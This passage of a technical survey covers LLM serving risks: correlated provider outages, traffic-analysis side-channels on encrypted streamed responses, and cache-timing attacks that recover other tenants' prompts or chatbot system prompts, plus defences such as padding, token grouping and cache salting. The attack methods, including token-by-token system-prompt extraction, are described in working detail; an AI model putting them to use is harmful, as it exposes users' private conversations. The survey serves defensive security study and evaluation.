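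Cancellation can also hurt honest users, because a short loss of signal can destroy a response that has been running for several minutes. Long tasks that don't need an immediate answer are better suited to a batch service, which collects requests and returns the results later. Anthropic's batch service has its own rate limits and no ramp limits, and accepts up to 100,000 requests in a batch.

### When the fallback fails too

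Many applications fall back to a second provider when their usual model is unavailable or too slow. If each provider is down 0.5 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of the first provider's downtime coincides with the second's, both are down for more than four hours a year.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that failures at several providers overlapped on 3 September 2026. Requests to several Claude models, through both Anthropic's apps and its API, failed more often than usual that morning until 9:16 Pacific Time. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. Grok's API and apps failed around the same time, some for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute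 partners". At OpenAI, a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from about 7:43 to 8:17, followed by another period of errors.

None of the explanations mentioned an attack. No common cause has been publicly confirmed, and the three outages may have coincided by chance. But the apology shows that other companies depended on the Memphis centre, so two providers can share a building. An application that used Claude and fell back on Grok could have lost both. Xinhua doesn't list OpenAI's API among the affected services, so falling back on that may have worked.

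A customer can ask providers which data centres and cloud companies they depend on, but may not get a detailed answer. Shared parts are easier to find in the customer's own systems. For example, if both routes go through the same gateway, a fault in the gateway cuts off both.

A second provider may also refuse the sudden load. Suppose an application normally uses a million input tokens a minute, and its unused fallback account has a ramp limit that starts at 100,000 and rises by 100,000 a minute. The account can't take the full load until the tenth minute. Sending part of the normal traffic there every day keeps the limit higher, but the team must then test and maintain the application on two models. During a widespread outage, many other customers will switch to the same provider at the same time.

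If an application automatically switches to a second provider when its allowance at the first runs out, hostile requests that exhaust the first allowance can run up another bill at the second. Both providers should draw on one budget, and the application should switch during outages but not when it reaches its own spending limit. When it reaches that limit, it can offer something cheaper, such as shorter answers, a smaller model or a queue for a human reply.

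## What can a network observer learn from encrypted responses?

A network observer, who may be an internet provider, a government agency or the owner of a Wi-Fi router, can see the length of each encrypted message. The ciphers that TLS now commonly uses don't round it up, so

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) points out that this leak is a known property of TLS, not a break in its cryptography. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) describes such leaks in general as a by-product of prioritizing efficiency. Making all messages the same size would hide their lengths but waste bandwidth.

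If a server sends a response all at once, the observer learns its total length and how long it took. Streaming a 500-token response one token at a time also reveals the size of each token and the 499 intervals between tokens.

Suppose a medical chatbot answers "Your test was positive." and the server wraps each token in 100 bytes of fixed data. A space counts as part of the token that follows it.

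| Token | Your | test | was | positive | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with any space | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Message size in bytes | 104 | 105 | 104 | 109 | 101 |

The observer gets the token lengths by subtracting 100 from each size. Some services resend the whole text so far with every token, which gives sizes of 104, 109, 113, 122 and 123. The differences between consecutive sizes reveal the same lengths. However, "Your test was negative." and "Your loan was approved." also produce this sequence, so the observer needs other clues to tell which sentence was sent.

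### Rebuilding text from token lengths

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used the predictable style of chat assistants to infer the text of responses from token lengths. One language model reconstructs the opening sentence, and a second reconstructs each later sentence using the previous one as context. They trained both models on GPT-4 responses from a public dataset.

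On 10,000 test responses, the attack got the topic of the opening sentence right in 54.5 percent of cases and reproduced the sentence very closely in 28.9 percent. The abstract presents these as shares of all responses, but they cover only opening sentences. For complete responses, the figures were 38 and 5.5 percent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites slightly lower headline figures for the same work, 53 and 27 percent. The test for a correct topic was also lenient. One guess counted as correct even though it had "sleep patterns" where GPT-4 had written that alcohol harms "liver function".

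On captured traffic, the attack correctly identified the topic of 38 percent of opening sentences from ChatGPT's website and 18 percent from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. A version trained on general web text succeeded only 5 percent of the time. Much of the attack's accuracy therefore came from learning the assistant's writing style.

Providers responded quickly. Cloudflare added random padding to the streamed responses of its Workers AI service. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI padded the messages of its chat website and replaced the fixed pairs in its API with groups of varying size.

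### Timing differences from faster inference

A network observer can still see when tokens arrive, even if their lengths are hidden. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) exploited this timing, which is uneven under techniques such as speculative decoding. They found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests at the same speed, while the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy ones.

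Carlini and Nasr could tell from timing alone, with 94.7 percent accuracy, whether someone had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones. The same attack on Claude 3 Opus was at first only 60 percent accurate, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the packet's size revealed how many tokens it contained. Correcting for this raised the accuracy to 100 percent.

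Telling two known requests apart is much easier than identifying an unknown one. Using both timing and size, researchers distinguished medical from programming questions on the ChatGPT website about 80 percent of the time. They identified which of ten languages a response was in 48 or 49 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Timing patterns can also go out of date. After about a month, an attack trained on GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model, while attacks on Claude worked as well as before. An attacker can retrain with a few hundred new queries. All of these attacks require observing the victim's traffic, unlike the cache attacks, in which another tenant times only their own requests.

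### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercially available models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each sent once. They added extra spaces to the prompts, which reduced the effect of caching, and used a high randomness setting, which made the responses vary.

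For every response, they recorded the size of each encrypted message and the time since the previous one. They then trained three kinds of classifier on this data:

- LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.
- An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step.
- A version of BERT, a language model, adapted to read sizes and times as if they were words.

They kept a fifth of the money-laundering questions out of training, so the classifiers had to recognise new wordings.

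They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic. Recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a conversation usually raises precision and lowers recall, and the curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds. The area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and a random one scores the share of target conversations in the test data, which McDonald and Bar Or put at 50 percent.

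The table gives the best AUPRC for nine of the models. It also gives the precision that McDonald and Bar Or projected for an observer who faces 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic.

| Model and host | Best AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% | 4.4 |
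| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 84.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 17.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 55.3 |
| Nova Pro, Amazon | 77.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.2 |

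McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models exceeded 98 percent. Their results table has 13 at 98 percent or more and 17 above 97 percent, but the discrepancy hardly changes the conclusion. The table lists GPT-4o mini twice, and it leaked less when Microsoft hosted it, so leakage evidently depends on how a provider serves a model as well as on the model itself.

Sizes alone were enough for most of the vulnerable models. Timing alone never scored above about 85 percent, but it was more informative than size for Gemini, which sends many tokens at once.

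### How often would an alarm be right?

A high AUPRC on a balanced test set says little about how useful an attack is when the topic is rare. Suppose an observer watches 10,001 conversations, of which one is on the target topic. The classifier detects 90 percent of target conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On average it raises 0.9 correct alarms and 100 false ones:

share of alarms that are right = 0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9 percent

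If the false-alarm rate were 0.01 percent instead, there would be on average one false alarm per 10,000 conversations, and 47 percent of alarms would be correct. An observer looking for one conversation in 10,000 therefore needs a false-alarm rate far below 1 percent, and can get it by accepting that it will miss most target conversations. For example, a government looking for dissidents may be satisfied with finding 5 percent of them.

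The projected precision of 100 percent should be read cautiously for the same reason. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. If so, "100 percent" means that the classifier raised no false alarms on those questions. A single false alarm would have reduced the projected precision to 10.5 percent at 50 percent recall, exactly the figure given for four of the models. Even zero false alarms in 2,340 attempts is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 13 in 10,000. At that rate, only 4 percent of alarms would be correct at 50 percent recall. Microsoft warns that the precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of data the researchers collected.

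The experiment compared one topic with general questions, so it doesn't show whether a classifier could separate money laundering from a subject like tax law. But attackers could do better than McDonald and Bar Or, because more training data kept improving the results on GPT-4o and an observer can watch the same person repeatedly. In the first example above, suppose that one user in 10,001 keeps asking about the topic. If errors are independent, a user whose two observed conversations are both flagged is that person 45 percent of the time. With three flagged out of three, the figure is about 99 percent. Errors may well not be independent, because an accountant's ordinary questions could trigger the same false alarm every day.

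### Counting accepted guesses

Speculative decoding leaks information through packet size as well as timing, because the server may send all the tokens from one pass in a single packet. The more guesses the main model accepts, the larger the packet. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) showed that the sequence of packet sizes is distinctive enough to identify a prompt.

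One attack targets a hypothetical medical chatbot that answers a fixed set of 50 questions. The attacker sends each question up to 30 times in advance, records the packet sizes, and trains a classifier to match a victim's traffic to one of the 50 questions. Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time.

| Method of guessing | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | At temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
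| REST, which looks up continuations in a store of text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD, which uses a smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE, which reuses word sequences from earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE, which predicts from the main model's internal state | 77.6% | 24.0% |

At higher temperatures the response varies more between runs, so the recorded patterns match less well. The EAGLE test was the most realistic, with a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the client. Under the same conditions, an attack based only on timing reached 14.4 percent.

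These results depend on the attacker knowing all the possible questions. When Wei and colleagues reworded the questions, accuracy fell to at most 40 percent for REST and about 20 percent for BiLD and LADE. When they trained the classifier on a separate list of common diseases, it named a disease with symptoms similar to the correct one in 23 to 36 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for guessing. The attack can therefore suggest the topic of an unfamiliar question, but it can't recover the wording.

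Padding every token to the same length doesn't stop this attack, since the packet's size still shows how many tokens it contains. Wei and colleagues report accuracy above 50 percent even with this padding. A customer can also exploit REST without watching anyone's traffic. Any token that the engine guesses correctly must be in its store, so the team was able to extract about 200,000 distinct sequences by prompting the model for three hours. An operator who uses REST should therefore keep private text out of the store.

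### What the defences hide and what they cost

| Defence | Leakage before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | AUPRC 97.5% to 92.9% on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini; REST accuracy 100% to about 30% | Token data grows about 5 to 9 times in the REST, LADE and BiLD tests |
| Padding to a constant size | Accuracy falls to 2%, the level of guessing | Token data grows 230 times |
| Grouping tokens | AUPRC 98.2% to 94.8% with groups of five on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini; LADE accuracy 65% to 9% and REST 100% to 52% when grouping 20 passes | Text appears in bursts |
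| Injecting fake packets | AUPRC 98.1% to 93.3% on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | Two to three times the traffic |
| Turning streaming off | Total size and total time still visible | The user waits for the whole response |

The AUPRC figures come from McDonald and Bar Or, and the accuracy figures come from Wei and colleagues. The two scales measure different tasks, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for their summary because their defences worked especially poorly on it. For most other models they tested, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk.

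Random padding helps only partly, because random additions tend to average out over hundreds of messages and the timing doesn't change. Even so, the drop from 97.5 to 92.9 percent matters more than it appears to. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4 percent against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers, yet at 20 percent recall only 1.5 percent of its alarms would have been right. McDonald and Bar Or conclude that padding probably makes current attacks impractical. That is reasonable if the observer is searching for a rare topic among strangers, but less reassuring if the observer already suspects a particular person.

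The 230-fold overhead of constant padding is calculated from the token text alone, without the data wrapped around it. With a 150-byte wrapper like the one Carlini and Nasr saw at Anthropic, an average message would grow from about 154 to 1,174 bytes, less than eightfold. Constant padding also leaves timing visible. To hide it, the server would have to send packets at a fixed rate, which delays tokens when the model is fast and requires dummy packets when it is slow.

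Grouping tokens uses no extra bandwidth, but the user sees text less often. At 35 milliseconds per token, groups of five arrive every 175 milliseconds, which most readers would hardly notice. Groups of 55 tokens, as with Gemini 1.5 Flash, would arrive about every two seconds. Group size isn't a reliable guide to safety, because Alibaba's Qwen models sent about as many tokens per message as the groups of five in the simulation, and the attack still scored 99 percent against them.

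Without streaming, a 500-token response that takes 17 seconds would show nothing until the end, but its length can still reveal something about the prompt. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six categories, such as coding and summarisation. Using only the volume of the response, they classified 37 percent correctly, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Using all the size and timing information from the stream raised this to 67 percent.

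### Which providers have fixed it?

McDonald and Bar Or notified 28 providers in June 2025 and published in November. All their main results date from before the fixes.

| Provider | What it deployed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Random padding for Workers AI | March 2024 |
| OpenAI | Random text in an extra field called "obfuscation" | August 2025 |
| xAI | A fix, without published details | August 2025 |
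| Mistral | An extra field called "p" with a similar effect | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | The same kind of field as OpenAI, for models on Azure | October 2025 |

Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already grouped tokens, probably to send fewer messages rather than to protect privacy. McDonald and Bar Or report that some providers declined to make changes and others never replied, without naming them. They published before-and-after measurements of a deployed fix only for Azure.

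OpenAI includes the extra field by default, but customers who trust the network can turn off this protection to save bandwidth, according to the company's reference page for programmers, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*.

A more common gap is that the padding protects only the connection between the provider and the application. If a company builds a chatbot on a padded API, its server removes the padding and usually streams the text to the user one token at a time. In the NetEcho study, Zhang and colleagues examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chat websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Popular tools for building chatbots, such as Next.js, had no built-in support for padding.

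Zhang and colleagues then tested how well a classifier could assign medical and legal conversations to one of ten topics. For medical conversations, it was right 73 percent of the time through the GPT-4o API, which grouped tokens, and 92 percent of the time through a chatbot built on GPT models. Accuracy was still about 90 percent for a vLLM chatbot with padding on its upstream connection. They derived some of this traffic data from the text of the responses instead of captured packets, so a real observer would face more noise. They describe Cloudflare as the only company that openly pads its API, so the GPT-4o result probably doesn't reflect OpenAI's August 2025 fix.

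The same team tried to recover whole conversations. The attacker first uses the application as an ordinary customer and records how its traffic varies with the text. The attacker then uses a language model to draft conversations that would produce traffic like the victim's, and sends the drafts to the application to see which match best. The team reports recovering an average of about 70 percent of the information in each conversation. But it counts an attack as successful if the recovered text reaches 50 percent similarity in meaning to the original, so a successful attack can still get important details wrong.

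An application's developer can fix this leak by padding or grouping the messages sent to the user's browser. Microsoft suggests that users choose a provider that has deployed a fix, turn streaming off, avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, or use a VPN, which sends all traffic through an encrypted tunnel. A VPN hides from the local network which service someone is using and mixes that service's traffic with other traffic. It generally doesn't change the sizes or timing of the messages, and the VPN company can see the connection that leaves its servers.

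### Agents leave a longer trail

An agent may call a model dozens of times for one task, and the pattern of calls can reveal what the agent is doing. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of task about 86 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Padding alone would not hide the task, because the classifier was still right 54 to 59 percent of the time without any features based on message size, using mainly the timing and order of calls.

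By watching a single agent in the team, the classifier identified the task with 67 to 78 percent accuracy, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy fell to 52 percent when the classifier had been trained on teams organised differently. The researchers ran all the agents on one small Llama model on their own server and captured the traffic inside that machine. The classifier only had to choose among ten known tasks. An observer on the open internet would have to separate the agents' traffic from other traffic and deal with unfamiliar tasks.

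*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes AgentPrint, an attack that identifies which agent a person is using and then infers sensitive facts about that person from the agents they use over time. Organisations can use the same traffic patterns to check which agents their own staff are running, and *ANT* (2026) provides a dataset for developing these audits.

Agents that search the web also reveal information through the sites they visit. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) found in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* that a research agent contacts 70 to 140 domains. From the addresses and timing of these visits, they recovered over 73 percent of the information in the original prompts about the task and its subject, by their own similarity measure. A model provider's padding doesn't cover these visits, and agents make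 them even when the model runs on the user's own computer.

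## What can one customer learn about another through a shared cache?

A tenant who gets an unusually quick first token can infer that someone sharing the prefix cache has probably sent text with the same beginning.

### Telling a hit from a miss

Suppose a construction firm asks an assistant about a public tender document of 4,096 tokens. A competitor who wants to know whether anyone is preparing a bid sends the same document to the same service and times the first token of the response. On Sun and Xiao's L40S GPU, reusing 4,096 tokens saved about 300 milliseconds. If the first token takes 450 milliseconds on average when the document isn't cached (a miss), it takes about 150 when it is (a hit), so the competitor can set a threshold halfway between, at 300.

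Network delays and server load make these times vary. With a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the threshold lies three standard deviations from each average, so only about one measurement in 700 falls on the wrong side. For the same reliability with other savings, the competitor has to average several measurements:

measurements needed = (6 × standard deviation / time saved)²

That gives one measurement for the whole document. But a single 16-token block saves only about 1 millisecond, which would take 90,000 measurements.

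Repeating a measurement is also difficult because the competitor's own request puts the document into the cache, so every later probe is a hit whether or not anyone else sent the document. However, many services report how many input tokens came from the cache, so the competitor doesn't need to measure timing.

A cache hit shows that someone in the group sharing the cache sent the text, but not who, so it reveals more when the group is small. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* adds that probes can expose text that an application inserts, such as a date. It also says that knowing which entries the cache discards first helps an attacker estimate how recently someone used a prompt.

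### From confirming a text to recovering one

A customer may need only one probe to confirm that another customer sent a known text, but finding out which of several candidate texts was sent takes up to one probe per candidate, and each probe adds a chance of error. If a clinic's form letter can contain any of 50 diagnoses and each probe has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, probing for all 50 gives a 39 percent chance that at least one of the 49 wrong diagnoses looks like a hit.

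Recovering unknown text is much harder. A match has to start at the first token, so the attacker needs to know everything before the unknown part. With coding agents this is often possible, because their long standard instructions come before the user's request. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 publicly available sets of instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. An attacker could reproduce at least the first 1,559 tokens of each.

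The attacker then guesses the next token, keeps the guess that produces a longer match, and repeats. With C plausible tokens at each of n positions, this takes at most n × C guesses, while guessing the complete text at once takes up to Cⁿ. For eight positions with four options each, the maximum is 32 guesses instead of 65,536.

Larger cache blocks remove most of this advantage. If the engine reuses only full blocks of b tokens, a guess produces a longer match only when all b tokens are right, so each block takes up to Cᵇ guesses. With C = 10 plausible tokens per position and b = 16, that is 10¹⁶ guesses. The protection is much weaker if the attacker already knows most of the block. For example, a four-digit code in a familiar template has 10,000 possibilities, whatever the block size.

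### Recovering system prompts by timing

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, tried to recover a chatbot's confidential system prompt. The chatbot ran on the SGLang engine, which could match prompts token by token. The attacker could use the chatbot and also send text directly to SGLang, over a local network with steady delays.

This arrangement avoids the problem of the attacker's own probes filling the cache, because the chatbot puts its system prompt before every question. The attacker can clear the cache with unrelated requests, then ask the chatbot anything to reload the system prompt. An attacker trying to recover another user's private question can't reload it this way, because they can't make that user resend it.

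The team used a smaller language model, trained on similar system prompts, to propose the next token. They estimate that one matching token saves less than half a millisecond on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model they used. With a single measurement, they recognised 88 percent of cache hits and wrongly flagged 10 percent of misses as hits. With ten measurements, they recognised 99 percent of hits and wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of misses.

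The team reports recovering tokens with 89 percent accuracy, using an average of 111 requests per recovered token. That matches an average of 5.57 guesses per token with 20 requests per guess, 10 for the candidate and 10 for a comparison text known to miss the cache.

These figures are for single tokens, and the attack rarely got far into a prompt. Among 200 system prompts, the 100 best attempts recovered 11.6 tokens on average, and the longest recovered 81. Each attempt ended when the attacker couldn't find the next token in 80 guesses. When Song and colleagues limited cache sharing to units of at least four tokens, the recovery rate fell from 91.5 to 49 percent and the number of requests per token more than doubled.

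They also tested the easier task of confirming a known document, this time over the internet. They built a summarising application on DeepSeek's commercial API, with all users under the developer's single account. The documents were about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, enough for a two-second threshold to separate cache hits from misses easily. The attack was 89 percent accurate, with 5 percent false alarms.

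In this experiment, half of the documents that the attacker tested for had been uploaded. If one in 100 had been, and the attack detected 89 percent of uploads, only 15 percent of the documents it flagged would have been uploaded.

### Reading the order of service

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of responses instead of their exact timing. SGLang can serve waiting requests in order of how much of their text is already cached, longest match first.

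The attacker sends three groups of requests, all starting with the part of the victim's prompt that the attacker already knows. The first and last groups are identical fillers that end in one very unlikely token. The middle group contains the candidates, each ending in a different plausible token. Once the engine has processed the first fillers, the remaining fillers match the cache through their last token. A candidate matches as many tokens only if its last token is the next one in the victim's prompt. The correct candidate therefore keeps its place between the fillers, while the scheduler moves the wrong ones, which match one token less, behind all the fillers. The attacker sees which candidate's response arrives early and moves on to the next token.

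Wu and colleagues tested this on their own server, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and one A100 GPU. They assumed the attacker knows how the scheduler works and how the model splits text into tokens. The table shows how many prompts the attack recovered completely, followed by the average number of candidate requests per token.

| Target | Fill-in templates (180 prompts) | Role instructions (153) | Task instructions (1,000) |
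|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, with nothing known | 56; 212 | 120; 126 | 899; 172 |
| User's input, with the template known | 170; 132 | 151; 68 | 997; 50 |
| Template, with the input known | 102; 59 | 150; 21 | 995; 18 |

The paper's success rates of 95, 99 and 98 percent for the three targets include partial recoveries. The attack completely recovered only 31 percent of whole prompts based on fill-in templates. The request counts exclude filler requests and come from tests with a single victim, so a real attack would need more traffic.

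Most of the attacker's guesses go to a few rare words. More than 90 percent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but the token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 without background knowledge and 24 with it. When the attacker knew the template of a health calculator, 60 requests were enough to recover a user's gender, age, weight and height. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database* describes a later attack that uses specially trained guessing models and needs up to 12.48 times fewer requests per token.

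An attacker has less time on a busy server because other requests push the victim's prompt out of memory. The length of the recovered text held steady up to 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second, and then fell. Wu and colleagues didn't test PromptPeek on a public cloud service, where the attacker's requests may go to a different GPU from the victim's.

### Caches that match meaning

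A semantic cache stores finished responses and reuses one when a new question is similar enough in meaning. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so an attacker can easily tell them apart. The attacker also doesn't need to know the victim's exact wording.

Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could learn that a particular person was linked to a particular medical condition. They used GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with its default similarity threshold. One probe detected 81.4 percent of the victim's requests that contained both the name and the condition, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4 percent.

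With five probes, the attack raised a false alarm 5.6 percent of the time on average, but half of the requests in that average were about unrelated subjects and almost never caused one. When the victim had asked about the right person but a different condition, the rate was 15.2 percent. The attack is therefore better at showing that someone asked about a person's health than at identifying the illness.

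### Which commercial services shared their caches?

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. For each one, this Stanford team collected 250 response times for new random prompts and 250 for prompts whose beginning another request had just sent. They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

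D = maximum over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F(t) is the share of responses that arrived within t seconds, and D is the largest difference between F(t) for possible hits and F(t) for misses. If 70 percent of the possible hits but only 20 percent of the misses arrived within 0.3 seconds, D is at least 0.5. The team reported caching only if chance alone would produce a D as large as the one measured less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 measurements of each kind, D must be at least about 0.28 to meet that threshold.

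They looked for caching within one account, then within an organisation, then between unrelated customers. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, this sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation said.

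A negative result didn't prove that a provider had no cache. DeepSeek's responses reported cached tokens, yet the test showed no timing difference with prompts of 5,000 tokens. Song and colleagues did find a timing difference with documents at least twice as long.

The audit also showed that OpenAI's embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, is decoder-only, assuming it is a transformer. OpenAI hadn't disclosed this. Prompts with the same beginning but different endings produced cache hits, which is possible only if each token's keys and values depend only on that token and earlier ones. This is true of decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chat models. In some embedding models, every token influences every other, so a different ending would make the stored values useless.

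Gu, Li and colleagues also tried to recover prompts token by token but failed because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token over the internet. They notified the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service.

### The vLLM advisory

The same leak affects operators who run their own engine. GitHub's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* (28 May 2025) describes it in vLLM as CVE-2025-46570. The full text, which Corgea reproduces, reports a test with blocks of two tokens instead of the usual 16. A randomly chosen hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss 99 percent of the time when eight tokens matched and 57 percent of the time when one matched, where 50 percent would be chance. The advisory calls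 the 57 percent result a reasonable distinction, but it is close to guessing, as one would expect if the engine can reuse only full blocks of two.

The test shows that an attacker can measure the difference, but it doesn't establish that they could easily recover unknown text from a normally configured server. The vulnerability has a correspondingly low severity score of 2.6 out of 10.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists vLLM 0.9.0 as the fixed version. The change came from a proposal by the contributor dr75, *Cache Salting for Secure and Flexible Prefix Caching in vLLM*, to add a value called a salt to the hash of a prompt's first block, so that only requests with the same salt can share blocks. vLLM's *Prefix caching* describes the salt as optional, so an operator who upgrades must still give each customer or trusted group its own salt to separate them.

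### How relays undo account-level isolation

Restricting a cache to one account doesn't separate a relay's customers if the relay sends all their requests through the same account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this in November and December 2025 with two customers of OpenRouter, a popular relay.

| Route | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, with separate accounts | No sharing found | No sharing found | No sharing found |
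| OpenRouter's own credentials | Hits in all responses that reported a count | Hits about 42 milliseconds faster | Hits in 4.8 percent of requests |
| OpenRouter, with each customer's own provider key | No sharing found | No sharing found | No sharing found |

The 2024 audit found that Fireworks shared its cache between customers. Fireworks appears to have since fixed the problem for direct customers, but OpenRouter's customers remained exposed. The reported token counts revealed sharing at Groq that timing alone would not have shown. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply after receiving an invitation.

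Sun and colleagues investigated where the separation fails, using four requests from two accounts that they controlled, here called Alice and Bob:

1. Alice sends a new random text, and the provider reports no cached tokens.
2. Bob sends the same text. Cached tokens here mean that the two share a cache.
3. Alice sends it again. If the provider still reports no cached tokens, it may never have stored the text, and the test is inconclusive.
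4. Bob sends a different random text, which should produce no cached tokens.

The researchers ran this test on five open-source gateways that operators use to build relays. By default, none gave each customer a separate provider credential. With a shared credential, Bob could detect Alice's text through all five, with both OpenAI and Anthropic models. On OpenRouter, the researchers found sharing for 12 of 28 widely used models. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and they did not test the other four.

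Buying more credentials doesn't necessarily keep customers' caches separate. Three of the gateways choose a credential separately for each request, so extra credentials spread a customer's prompts over more caches. Separate API keys within one OpenAI organisation share a cache. Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its direct API but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with one organisation and more than 100 customers has to put some customers in the same workspace.

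The same team also recovered unknown text through a commercial relay. The secret was a sequence of eight words, each chosen from the same four, and the relay reported cached tokens one by one. The attack got all eight words right. The experiment took 258 requests, in line with the formula

requests = 2 + 2n(3C + 4)

for n positions and C candidates at each. Nearly half of the requests repeated the attack without a victim, to check that the attacker's own probes hadn't caused the result. With a dictionary of 2,048 words, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests, or about 49,000 without the check.

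Few routes are this favourable to an attacker. Among 11 Grok models on one relay, only one consistently reported cached tokens in steps of one, and two reported them in blocks of 128. In a simulation with 192 word positions, only 16 or 17 could be identified when tokens were reported in groups of eight. Two commercial trials with eight candidates per position stopped early because a comparison request missed the cache. Sun and colleagues found no stable commercial setting in which they could recover arbitrary text.

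### Has anyone used this outside research?

None of these studies reports an attack on a real customer. The attacks on commercial services and relays used accounts and texts that the researchers controlled, and the most successful prompt recoveries took place on the researchers' own servers.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a probe is a valid request from a paying account and the victim still receives a normal response. Recovering text is easier to detect, since it takes many requests that differ only in their last few tokens. But if a relay sends all its customers' requests through one account, the provider may be unable to tell which customer sent them.

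## Can a shared cache be made private without losing its savings?

A provider can stop one customer from detecting another's text by giving each account a separate prefix cache. That also ends all reuse between accounts, so researchers have tried to keep some of it by sharing only text that seems harmless, cutting off reuse that looks suspicious, or delaying fast responses until they look like cache misses.

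### A separate cache for each account

In vLLM, operators can separate customers' caches by giving each customer a salt, an extra value included in the hash of a prompt's first block. The salt also changes the hashes of all later blocks, so customers with different salts can't share any cached blocks. SGLang stores prefixes in a tree, so each customer needs a separate root instead. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) also describes adding the salt later, at the point where prompts diverge from a common template, so that customers share only the template. A cache hit on the template reveals little if every request to the application begins with it.

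The operator's gateway should set the salt, because a customer who could send someone else's salt would join that customer's cache.

The cost depends on how much reuse crosses accounts. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured this in three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Reuse within one user | Reuse between users |
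|---|---|---|
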